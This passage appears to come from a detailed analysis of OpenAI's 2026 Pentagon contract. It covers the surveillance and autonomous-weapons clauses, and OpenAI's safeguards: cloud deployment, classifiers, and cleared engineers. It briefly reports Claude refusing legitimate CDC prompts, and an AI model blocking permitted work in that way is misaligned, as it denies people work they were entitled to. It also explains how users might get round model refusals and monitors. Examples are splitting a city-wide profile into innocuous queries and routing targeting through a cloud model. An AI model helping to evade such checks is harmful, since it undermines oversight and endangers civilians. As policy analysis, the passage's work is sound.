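### Whether the contract freezes the law

OpenAI says in its published answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if they later change. This matters because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, and OpenAI's conditions would restrict it little if they changed whenever the policy did.

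A user on X asked whether the Pentagon understood "applicable law" to mean the law at signing or the law at the time of use. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing. Her reply didn't say how the Pentagon interpreted the term. In a contract dispute, OpenAI's intention would matter little unless the Pentagon shared it or the contract's wording expressed it.

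Howard and Versweyveld, who quote this exchange, argue that the wording doesn't limit the contract to the laws in force when it was signed. The permission for "all lawful purposes" has no date. Lawyers can add such a limit with a "freezing clause". These clauses occur mainly in international investment agreements, and they would be unnecessary if references to the law were frozen by default. OpenAI has published no such clause. The secret part of the contract might contain one, but Howard and Versweyveld point out that a company defending its agreement would be expected to publish its best evidence.

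The weapons passage contains one date, 25 January 2023, which it gives for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing. Under that sentence, AI for autonomous weapons "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Pentagon deploys it. Howard and Versweyveld read this as a description of current policy that places no duty on anyone, but that reading may be hasty. Contracting parties don't usually write "must" just to inform each other, and these parties had no need to give the date if any later version of the directive would do. A court could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon promised to meet the 2023 testing standard.

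Even so, the date would freeze only the testing requirement. The condition about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. Since the drafters dated one reference and not the other, they probably meant the undated one to follow changes in policy.

Howard and Versweyveld also cite about 140 years of Supreme Court cases, but they overstate how much these support their argument. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), the Court held that an injured couple could no longer enforce a railroad's agreement to give them free passes for life, because Congress had since banned free passes. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1879), it held that a state could ban lotteries even after granting a company a charter to run one. Both cases show that a contract can't protect an activity that a later law forbids.

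OpenAI has the opposite worry, that the Pentagon will later permit something today's policy forbids. A supplier can refuse to support an activity without making it illegal or preventing Congress from legalizing it. Anthropic's two exceptions would have worked this way. Congress could still pass any law it liked under a freeze, contrary to Howard and Versweyveld's argument that a freeze would restrict its power to legislate. The Pentagon would have to use another company's model for whatever the new law allowed.

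*United States v. Winstar* (1996) is closer to OpenAI's situation because the government was a party to the contracts. Regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished it. The contracts required the banks to comply with "all applicable" statutes and regulations, which the Court read as including new ones. That supports the view that "applicable law" changes over time. But the Court still held the government liable to the banks for breaking its promise, which suggests that an explicit promise to OpenAI could have value even if the law changed.

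Howard and Versweyveld answer this with the "sovereign acts" doctrine, under which the government is not liable when its public and general acts affect its own contracts. A lower court has described the doctrine as inherent in every government contract. A statute that applies to everyone is clearly such an act, but it is less obvious that the Pentagon could escape a promise to one supplier by rewriting a directive for its own staff. The precedents therefore don't rule out a well-drafted freeze, and the weakness in OpenAI's position is that its published wording doesn't contain one.

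Several specialists share the broader criticism. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the only real restriction beyond the law was Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change "whenever it wants". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who also commented on Howard and Versweyveld's draft, agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, that the additions to "all lawful use" were mostly "window dressing". That description slightly understates the value of the reference to Department policy, which gives OpenAI grounds for complaint when the Pentagon breaks its own rules.

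Winning the argument about frozen law might also gain OpenAI very little. Freezing the 2023 directive would preserve its existing tests and perhaps the senior review, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A change in the law could even help OpenAI. If Congress passed a statute requiring human control, the statute would meet the condition in the contract and the prohibition would apply. A Senate committee has approved rules on autonomous weapons, but they face "an uncertain path" through the full Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

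### The revision that Trump ordered

The dispute became more pressing three months after OpenAI signed, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. No revised directive is publicly known, so the 2023 version remains the latest published text.

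The memorandum outlines only in general terms what the new version should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI but also for reliable and controllable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". An autonomous weapon would meet this definition if someone watched it and could shut it down, even if no one approved its attacks. If the Pentagon adopted this definition in the directive, it could argue that "human control" in OpenAI's contract means only supervision.

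Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the schedule. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up the introduction of weapons, shortened their testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian casualties, and that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating a system the Pentagon had introduced too quickly. He requested answers by 26 June.

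If the Pentagon shortens the testing, OpenAI can point to the dated reference in its contract and make a respectable case that the 2023 standard still applies to its models. If the Pentagon weakens the requirement for human judgment, OpenAI would have to rely on the undated words "Department policy", and the Pentagon could reply that its policy has changed.

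## OpenAI's wording on domestic surveillance

OpenAI published two versions of its surveillance terms, two days apart. The first, dated 28 February, mostly requires the Pentagon to obey existing law, which lets agencies buy data about Americans without a warrant. The second, dated 2 March, explicitly applies the limit on surveillance to purchased data. On a natural reading, the second version gives OpenAI much of what Anthropic was asking for when its talks collapsed over bulk data. But several lawyers think the Pentagon could read it so narrowly that it would forbid very little.

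### The text of 28 February

Under the first version, any handling of private information in intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 (which governs the intelligence agencies) and Pentagon directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose. The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". It also may not use it for domestic law enforcement, except as allowed by "other applicable law" and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing.

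All three sentences depend on rules that already bind the Pentagon. "Unconstrained" is a particularly weak word, since a programme that follows any rule is constrained in some sense. Laperruque (2026) pointed out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the listed authorities have rarely prevented large-scale surveillance. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a section of FISA, and ran programmes that gathered data on millions of people under Executive Order 12333.

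Another gap was that "private information" doesn't clearly cover information that anyone can buy, so location, browsing and financial records from data brokers would have remained "up for grabs", according to Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*.

The first text still had some value. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, explained in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that repeating a law in a contract can change who may complain when someone breaks it. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim a breach of its own agreement. She also found that the text gave OpenAI no independent right to forbid a lawful use, a right Anthropic had wanted.

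OpenAI said it accepted this wording because the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and the contract makes explicit that lawful use doesn't include it. This helps only if both sides mean the same thing by surveillance. When a user on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercial data at scale, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) showed that she was wrong, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the Pentagon as one of the buyers of such data.

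### What agencies may buy

The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to track a person's location electronically, but agencies have kept buying location records from brokers, who get them from sources such as phone apps. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, as saying that these purchases are lawful and that no law restricts using AI to analyse the records.

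"Lawful" here means that no statute forbids the practice and no court has stopped it. Laperruque, who works at the same group, notes that no independent court has ruled on the purchases and that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking the purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment.

The Pentagon has used this freedom. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that the agency's lawyers had approved it. US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if 1% of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans.

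Most of these records don't include a name, but it is often easy to work out. A phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another probably belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second. Its other stops might include a clinic, a mosque or a political meeting, and browsing and card records can add more detail. Analysts could always do this for a few people, but a model can do it for a whole city and can also interpret messages and web pages that older software couldn't. The profiles may also be wrong. Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026), warns that errors and bias in AI systems can magnify the harm.

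A second gap concerns Section 702 of FISA, which lets agencies intercept foreigners' communications without a warrant, including those with Americans. Officials can then search those communications for an American's name. The FBI ran 3.4 million such searches in 2021, according to ARI, an advocacy group.

Congress has closed neither gap. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the surveillance court approved a year of it in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not settled whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. Privacy groups want a renewal to address bought data too, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* urged in June. A company that objects to the analysis of bought data therefore still needs a contract that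 prohibits it.

### The amendment of 2 March

OpenAI negotiated the original deal between a Wednesday and a Friday. The following Monday its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a post he later shared on X that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said he had been trying to de-escalate the dispute, but that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He acknowledged problems with haste and communication, but didn't say that the first text had failed to protect anyone.

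According to Axios, Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework the contract. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, attributes the change to public backlash, not to any formal legal review. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of ChatGPT had helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store.

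The new language has two sentences. The first bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the model for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second adds that "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

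This closes the gap that "private information" left. It covers both purchase and use, so the limit applies even to data the Pentagon already owns. The new prohibition also drops the words "unconstrained" and "mass", which has attracted less notice. "Mass" appears in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's red lines. On its face, the clause therefore forbids deliberate surveillance of even a single American.

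The clause is also narrower than it sounds. FISA counts citizens and permanent residents as US persons, but not people on temporary visas or undocumented immigrants. If the contract uses the phrase in the same sense, the Pentagon could use an OpenAI model to profile either group without breaking this clause, though doing so might still be illegal.

The wording the parties finally signed is also unclear. Axios reported on 2 March that they had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. In September an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three of the company's red lines, including the one on mass domestic surveillance, but the quoted statement doesn't mention bought data. The Intercept's lawsuit produced a contract amendment dated 27 February with its "System Oversight" section entirely blacked out, and its reports don't describe a signed copy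 of the March wording. The released documents may not be the signed versions either. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that another OpenAI document was the executed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

Both sentences cover only purposeful conduct. EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that the government has for years claimed to surveil Americans only incidentally, because they talk to people it is monitoring abroad. The Pentagon could describe bulk purchases the same way. It might argue that it didn't buy the prayer app's data to follow Americans, even though it knew some users would be American.

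Officials have relied on this kind of word before. In 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly." Documents leaked by Edward Snowden a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

Tillipman is concerned that an analyst might ask the model to map a foreign network and receive detailed information on the Americans connected to it as a by-product. If the contract doesn't specify whether such results count, she writes, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". She suggests either defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or adding a procedure for handling them. The head of a law firm, quoted by TheZvi, was surprised that the clause doesn't cover recklessness or negligence, which are easier to prove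 than intent. An officer who carelessly exposed thousands of Americans' records might not have broken it.

These objections are stronger when the Pentagon is collecting data than when someone uses a model to search data the Pentagon already has, which is the main worry about AI surveillance. An officer who asks for a profile of everyone in Tulsa who attends a mosque is doing so deliberately, however the Pentagon got the records, so a government lawyer would have to rely on a different word in the terms to defend the request.

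### "Surveillance", "tracking" and "monitoring"

In comments that TheZvi reproduced, Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, tried to find that word by imagining himself as an "evil General Counsel" at the Pentagon who wants to keep using OpenAI's models to analyse bought data.

Carson's imagined lawyer starts with the word "surveillance". The contract cites FISA, which uses it as a technical term for acquiring communications with a device. Buying data legally involves no interception, so on this reading an agency that analyses the data it bought isn't conducting surveillance. The government already makes a similar argument about Section 702. Laperruque explains that it counts only the initial targeting and collection as surveillance, even when an official later searches the results for a particular American.

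The imagined lawyer has more trouble with "tracking" and "monitoring" because, as far as Carson recalls, they are not technical terms. The lawyer argues that both imply following someone over time. A single query for people who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York doesn't do that, so by this argument the Pentagon may run it and then run more like it.

A court might well reject the first step. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", whereas the contract says "domestic surveillance". It is also hard to see why the parties listed buying and analysing commercial data as an example if it can never be surveillance. The step about single queries is harder to dismiss, because the lawyer can concede that bought data is covered and still say that one search is neither tracking nor monitoring. That argument looks weaker if the search covers months of a person's movements, since it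 then gives the government much the same information as following that person would.

Laperruque lists cases that the wording leaves open. The military might use a model to sort travel patterns along military-controlled stretches of the border, to profile people who visited certain websites, or to assess threats before troops deploy to an American city. Sorting travel patterns looks the most like tracking, and calculating a threat score once from old records looks the least like it, although the score could affect the person more.

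"Personal or identifiable information" is also undefined. A data broker may sell location records under code numbers instead of names, and the Pentagon could argue that these aren't personal. They should still count as "identifiable" if a model can readily work out the names, but the published text doesn't make this clear.

### "The Department understands" and "applicable laws"

Carson's imagined lawyer particularly likes the words "the Department understands", and would argue that the drafters meant something weaker than a prohibition because they didn't write "this limitation prohibits". The law-firm head also thought the phrase adds little, but said it could help a court decide what the parties had agreed to. The phrase would probably help OpenAI more than this suggests, because if the Pentagon signed a statement that it understood the limit to cover bought data, it would have trouble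 telling a judge that it had understood the opposite.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" is the more serious problem. Tillipman thinks it may either reinforce the prohibition, by indicating that the law and the contract agree, or limit the prohibition to surveillance that is already illegal. She thinks the structure of the agreement favours the second reading, because OpenAI's terms repeatedly refer to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. On that reading, the amendment would add almost nothing, since buying the data is legal. Its scope would also depend on whether the contract locks in current law or follows later changes.

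Her reading fits the first sentence better than the second. If the clause forbade only illegal surveillance, mentioning commercially acquired data would add little, because the government regards those purchases as legal. The second sentence makes most sense as a limit beyond current law. But readers have to infer this, and the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding "even where otherwise lawful".

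### Why the Pentagon agreed

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the amendment a significant improvement, but was confused about why the Pentagon had accepted it just after punishing Anthropic for asking for something very similar. He wondered whether officials had cared less about the restrictions than about Anthropic's leadership. Tillipman's explanation is that OpenAI's terms look like an agreement about the law, which the Pentagon interprets, while Anthropic wanted a prohibition it could enforce itself. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". That could mean the Pentagon was happy to give up analyzing bought data, or that the official didn't think the Pentagon had given up anything.

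Carson thought the clause would be valuable if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith, because it would go beyond "current (bad) law" by restricting the use of commercial datasets for intelligence. He thought that most officials act in good faith, though not always. Within days, he told The Intercept that the wording was "no guardrail at all" and that he no longer trusted OpenAI's account of it. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so his view of OpenAI warrants some caution, but readers can check his arguments about the wording against the text.

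Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, defended the agreement in a personal blog post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He thinks critics have focused too much on the "legalese". In his view, a contract matters mainly as a record of a shared understanding, and he was glad that this one explicitly covers the analysis of commercial data. He also relies on OpenAI's technical safeguards to detect surveillance.

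Barak is right that most contracts work because both sides want them to, and few people consult the wording until something goes wrong. But on the day OpenAI signed, the Pentagon was reportedly still asking Anthropic for permission to analyse Americans' data in bulk. That casts doubt on whether OpenAI and the Pentagon share an understanding about domestic surveillance, which makes the exact wording more important.

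If the two sides disagreed, the Pentagon's interpretation would prevail at first. Tillipman explains that a contractor's remedy usually comes months or years after the contested use. Even if OpenAI terminated the contract, the Pentagon would already have run the searches. The Pentagon gave all four companies their 2025 awards as "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules, and the released OpenAI papers amend the company's award. Under such an agreement, a company has only the dispute procedures it negotiated, and OpenAI hasn't published any.

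### The exclusion of the NSA

OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. The company's page says that serving them would require a new agreement, while Altman wrote of a "follow-on modification" to the existing one. This is stricter than Anthropic's last offer, which would have let the NSA use Claude on material collected under FISA.

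Neither of the two published sentences contains the exclusion. Carson said he didn't believe it was in the contract, because the exclusion would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national-security lawyer, said any such restriction, if real, would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Their doubts are reasonable, but neither had seen the contract.

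OpenAI doesn't present the exclusion as permanent. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". Barak wrote that starting with easier cases was sensible and that OpenAI's leaders had promised to announce any change publicly.

While it lasts, the exclusion resolves part of an earlier objection. Before the amendment, Mulligan told a colleague that the contract didn't cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. Jain replied that this wouldn't solve the problem, because the Defense Intelligence Agency also works under Title 10, which governs military operations, and could analyse bought data under that title. Excluding whole agencies rules out that use, provided the exclusion covers that agency, as Barak says it does.

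Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful but asks how it would work in a joint task force, where intelligence staff work alongside other users. He also asks what would stop an intelligence agency from getting another part of the Pentagon to run a query for it. OpenAI has not published an answer to either question.

The exclusion also doesn't cover military commands that do similar work. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract to train Cyber Command staff on AI platforms when it made the announcement. One officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, but the command is a military force, not an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict what OpenAI said. Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app's data, isn't an intelligence agency either. If it wanted to search that data with an OpenAI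 model, the exclusion wouldn't stop it, and OpenAI would have to rely on the disputed wording of the surveillance clause.

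## OpenAI's technical and staffing safeguards

OpenAI tells critics of its contract that the wording is only part of the protection. It argues that its red lines are "more enforceable" than Anthropic's because the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety stack around it, and OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside the users. If these safeguards work as described, they could stop a request that the contract fails to prevent, because the model would refuse it or an OpenAI employee would notice it.

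Altman described much the same arrangement at a meeting with employees on 27 February, a few hours before he announced the deal. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) cites a source at the meeting and a written summary of it. Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and decide which models to deploy and where. If a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. OpenAI's announcement lists the safety stack and the cloud limit as parts of the agreement, but the contract passages it quotes mention neither.

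### Cloud-only deployment

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agreement allows OpenAI's models only in "cloud networks". In a cloud deployment, the model stays on servers in a data centre and users reach it over a network. The alternative is to put it on "edge" systems, which in the military could include aircraft and drones.

A cloud deployment need not run on OpenAI's own computers. ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for federal agencies in 2025, can run in Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI hasn't said who runs the servers for the classified deployment. Whoever runs them can control what leaves the network, including the records OpenAI would need to check for misuse.

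One advantage of the cloud limit over the other safeguards is that it works without anyone reading classified requests. If OpenAI never supplies a copy of the model for drones, a drone that loses contact with the data centre also loses the model. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links, and the limit keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons that operate this way.

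OpenAI wrote that its cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". The claim about edge deployment is wrong, because Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computer is.

Suppose a drone circles over a road and sends pictures to a data centre every few seconds. A model there picks out a vehicle that fits its instructions, and a program sends the vehicle's coordinates back. The drone's own software, which can be quite simple, then guides the drone to the coordinates and carries out the attack. Nobody has approved the target, and the model has run only in the cloud. The delay would rule out some tasks, such as shooting down a missile, but not an attack on a parked truck.

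Anthropic turned down a cloud limit in its own talks for this reason. TheZvi adds that Anthropic thought the limit would make no difference, because a model used this way would run in the cloud anyway. The largest models need racks of specialised chips that a small drone can't carry, so the Pentagon may have given up little by agreeing to OpenAI's condition. But Anthropic's view is a bit too dismissive, because developers also make small models that run on modest hardware, and the condition would keep OpenAI's small models off drones too.

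Models on servers already help with targeting. US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in the bombardment of Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. The report shows that a model can be close to the decision to attack without running on the weapon, though it doesn't show that Claude picked targets without a person. The Pentagon also plans to use the models on its classified cloud networks to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", a phrase quoted in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office.

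The cloud limit does not prevent surveillance, since analysing millions of phone locations is normally done in a data centre. OpenAI seems to accept this. When it explains why the Pentagon can't use its models for mass surveillance, it cites the safety stack, the contract, existing law and its staff, but not the cloud limit.

### The safety stack

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack and won't supply models with the guardrails off. As The Intercept complained in March, OpenAI hasn't explained what the stack for classified work consists of, beyond saying that it includes classifiers.

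Safety training normally teaches a model to refuse some requests. These refusals are built into the model, so they work without anyone at OpenAI seeing the request, even on a network the company can't reach. But the model often lacks context. If an officer asks it to rank the vehicles in an image by military value, the request can look the same whether the answer goes to a person or straight to a launcher. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless for the targeting support that the contract allows, but answering them could support an autonomous weapon. Surveillance raises a similar problem because a user can split the profiling of a whole city into many searches that each look ordinary.

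Refusals can also block work that nobody objects to. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling against the Pentagon by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Military users will ask for similar fixes, and each time OpenAI will have to decide how much its model should still refuse.

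A classifier can catch some of what the model misses. It has to read the classified text, but it can do so inside the classified network without anyone at OpenAI seeing it. If the system keeps a log, software can also compare requests over time, which makes it more likely to spot the city-wide profile. It would still have trouble with the launcher unless it had information about where the answers went.

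OpenAI says its set-up goes beyond automatic blocking and lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. To do that, OpenAI staff have to see what the classifiers flag, and usually the requests themselves, because a flag may be a false alarm. Those staff need the right clearances and the Pentagon's permission to see this material. OpenAI hasn't said whether it has that permission, or what happens if the Pentagon disagrees with its judgment about a request.

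OpenAI also says it will update its classifiers, which would let it respond to new kinds of misuse, but on a classified network it probably can't do this whenever it likes. The U.S. District Court noted that the Pentagon and the cloud providers test every new Claude model before they approve it for operational use. Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that even for unclassified work, the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product in August only after months of security testing. A classifier is much smaller than a language model, so the Pentagon might approve it faster. But if the Pentagon has to approve each update, it can delay one it dislikes.

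The evidence that the Pentagon must respect a refusal comes almost entirely from Altman. He said that agencies could not force a model to perform a task it refuses, and that OpenAI would otherwise act mostly as an adviser, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. Operational decisions would belong to officials such as Hegseth. On 3 March Altman told employees he hoped having the best models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). That remark suggests he is relying on OpenAI's bargaining power at least as much as on a contractual right, though the Pentagon could use Grok for requests that OpenAI's models refuse.

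TheZvi reports deep scepticism that refusals can stop the Pentagon, or that a contract for all lawful purposes lets OpenAI build refusals into its models. OpenAI's March amendment strengthens its position on surveillance. Even if Pentagon lawyers interpret the ban on surveillance through purchased data narrowly, OpenAI can cite the ban as its reason for blocking such requests, and the Pentagon would then have to get around OpenAI's software as well as the contract's wording. OpenAI has weaker grounds for blocking weapons requests, because the weapons clause applies only where another rule requires human control. It still appears better placed than Google, which reportedly has to adjust its filters when the government asks.

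It is odd that the Pentagon would give OpenAI this much control, given what it was saying about Anthropic. On 2 March, the day OpenAI announced its amendment, Emil Michael wrote a memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" in the middle of a military operation. Government lawyers later backed away from the idea that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, but they still argued that it might secretly change a model before deployment to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". OpenAI says openly that it will build its own limits into its safeguards and keep updating them.

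The Pentagon may have objected to this power only when Anthropic held it, or only to secret changes. The U.S. District Court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which makes the first explanation plausible. Another possibility is that OpenAI's contract gives the company less control than its website suggests.

### Engineers and researchers with clearances

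OpenAI promised to send forward-deployed engineers to help the government, with safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". At their best, they could supply context the software lacks. For example, an engineer who helps connect the model to a drone programme can find out whether a person approves the targets, and one who helps set up a database search can see whose records it covers.

Access to secret material requires a "need to know" as well as a security clearance, so the Pentagon can keep even an engineer with a Top Secret clearance out of a particular programme. An engineer who has access and sees something wrong may not be able to tell OpenAI's leaders, because they may not have access themselves, and could commit a crime by telling the public.

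As far as outsiders can tell, the contract gives OpenAI's engineers a supporting role. According to The Intercept, the version dated 27 February provides for them to help government employees set up and use the system. The military can deploy them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run operations around the world. The passages The Intercept quotes contain no instruction to look for misuse. Reporting a command would also be awkward for an engineer whose job is to make the system useful to it.

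The Intercept asked how a few experts could oversee an organisation with over 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of those people will never use the classified system, and the experts wouldn't have to watch every user if classifiers flagged suspicious requests. But the experts would still need to see those requests, which requires the same permission as the rest of OpenAI's monitoring.

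"In the loop" is also vague. OpenAI says elsewhere on the same page that the researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like reviewing how the system performs than approving what it does. Requiring a researcher to approve sensitive requests before the model answered would be a strong safeguard, but OpenAI probably doesn't mean that, because it would give the company the kind of say in operations that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking.

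### Whether Claude Gov had fewer guardrails

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It added that other labs had weakened their technical guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. TheZvi objected that Claude Gov already had trained refusals, classifiers that could block requests and engineers who could monitor queries.

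The August court order contradicts part of that account. In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block anything or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. The U.S. District Court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The order doesn't dispute that Claude Gov had trained refusals.

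Anthropic had a motive to play down its control in court, because the Pentagon was calling it a potential saboteur. But its employees gave these details under oath, and the government, which has the system, offered no evidence against them. Their testimony deserves more weight than TheZvi's account, which relies partly on private sources. The two accounts of the engineers may both be true, since someone sitting beside a user can read queries that the company can't see from its offices.

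OpenAI was therefore right that Anthropic depended mainly on its contract to prevent the two forbidden uses, and a classifier that could block requests and alert OpenAI's staff would be a stronger technical safeguard than Claude Gov's monitor. But OpenAI's models weren't yet running on classified networks, so it was comparing its plans with a system already in use. It also counted its contract among the extra guardrails, although Anthropic's terms forbade both uses outright, while OpenAI's weapons clause has exceptions.

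In an internal memo that The Information published and the court order quotes, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a rival hours after the Pentagon had cut off his company, so his opinion alone is weak evidence. Better evidence is Anthropic's testimony that, after well over a year of working on classified networks, it still couldn't read a prompt or stop a model there. OpenAI would need far better access than that to verify anything independently, and it hasn't shown that it has it.

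### The contracts released in September

The contract papers released to The Intercept in September 2026 include one version of OpenAI's contract for classified deployment, dated 27 February. Its redacted "System Oversight" section could be the best evidence of what OpenAI may monitor, but it could equally describe how the Pentagon supervises its own users.

Google's papers, like xAI's, have no such section, but the government had not yet produced either company's agreement for classified networks.

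Another OpenAI document in the release, a modification of the 2025 prototype contract labelled P00003, lists work that OpenAI had to deliver. This includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". When The Intercept asked about the phrase, OpenAI and the Pentagon both denied that it was in the final contract. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an early draft, and that OpenAI had rejected it and had never agreed to such language.

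There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nobody had marked the document as a draft. A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit also confirmed that the document was the signed version.

Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested the document might be a draft and promised a full account of the mistake, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version".

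A records office could easily have released the wrong file, and the February signatures show only that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, not necessarily this one. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only "active" contracts, so it would be true even if the two sides had signed a contract containing the phrase and later replaced it. Neither side has published the signed page, which would settle the question.

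It is also unclear how much the phrase would have required. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks it probably means little or no safeguards, but it could be less sweeping. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, so a model for military planning has to refuse less, but it could answer nearly everything and still refuse to profile a city. However, the quoted definition makes no exception for OpenAI's red lines, and a company that had promised minimal refusals would have trouble defending a safety stack that blocked lawful requests. Even if OpenAI rejected the wording, the Pentagon had asked for a model that rarely refuses, not long before it signed an agreement that, by OpenAI's account, lets the company decide what the model refuses.

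The 27 February contract has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text under it, so outsiders can't check whether the definition changed. The Justice Department's lawyer told The Intercept that the "correct document" would follow, but gave no date. No later release is publicly known.

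## Google's stated limits and its lack of a veto

Google, which had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, signed its agreement last, on 27 April 2026. According to press reports, it kept less control than OpenAI. The agreement names both uses Anthropic refused to allow, but only as things the model "should not be used for". Google also reportedly accepted that it has no veto over lawful operations and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it decides what its own safety stack blocks.

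### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

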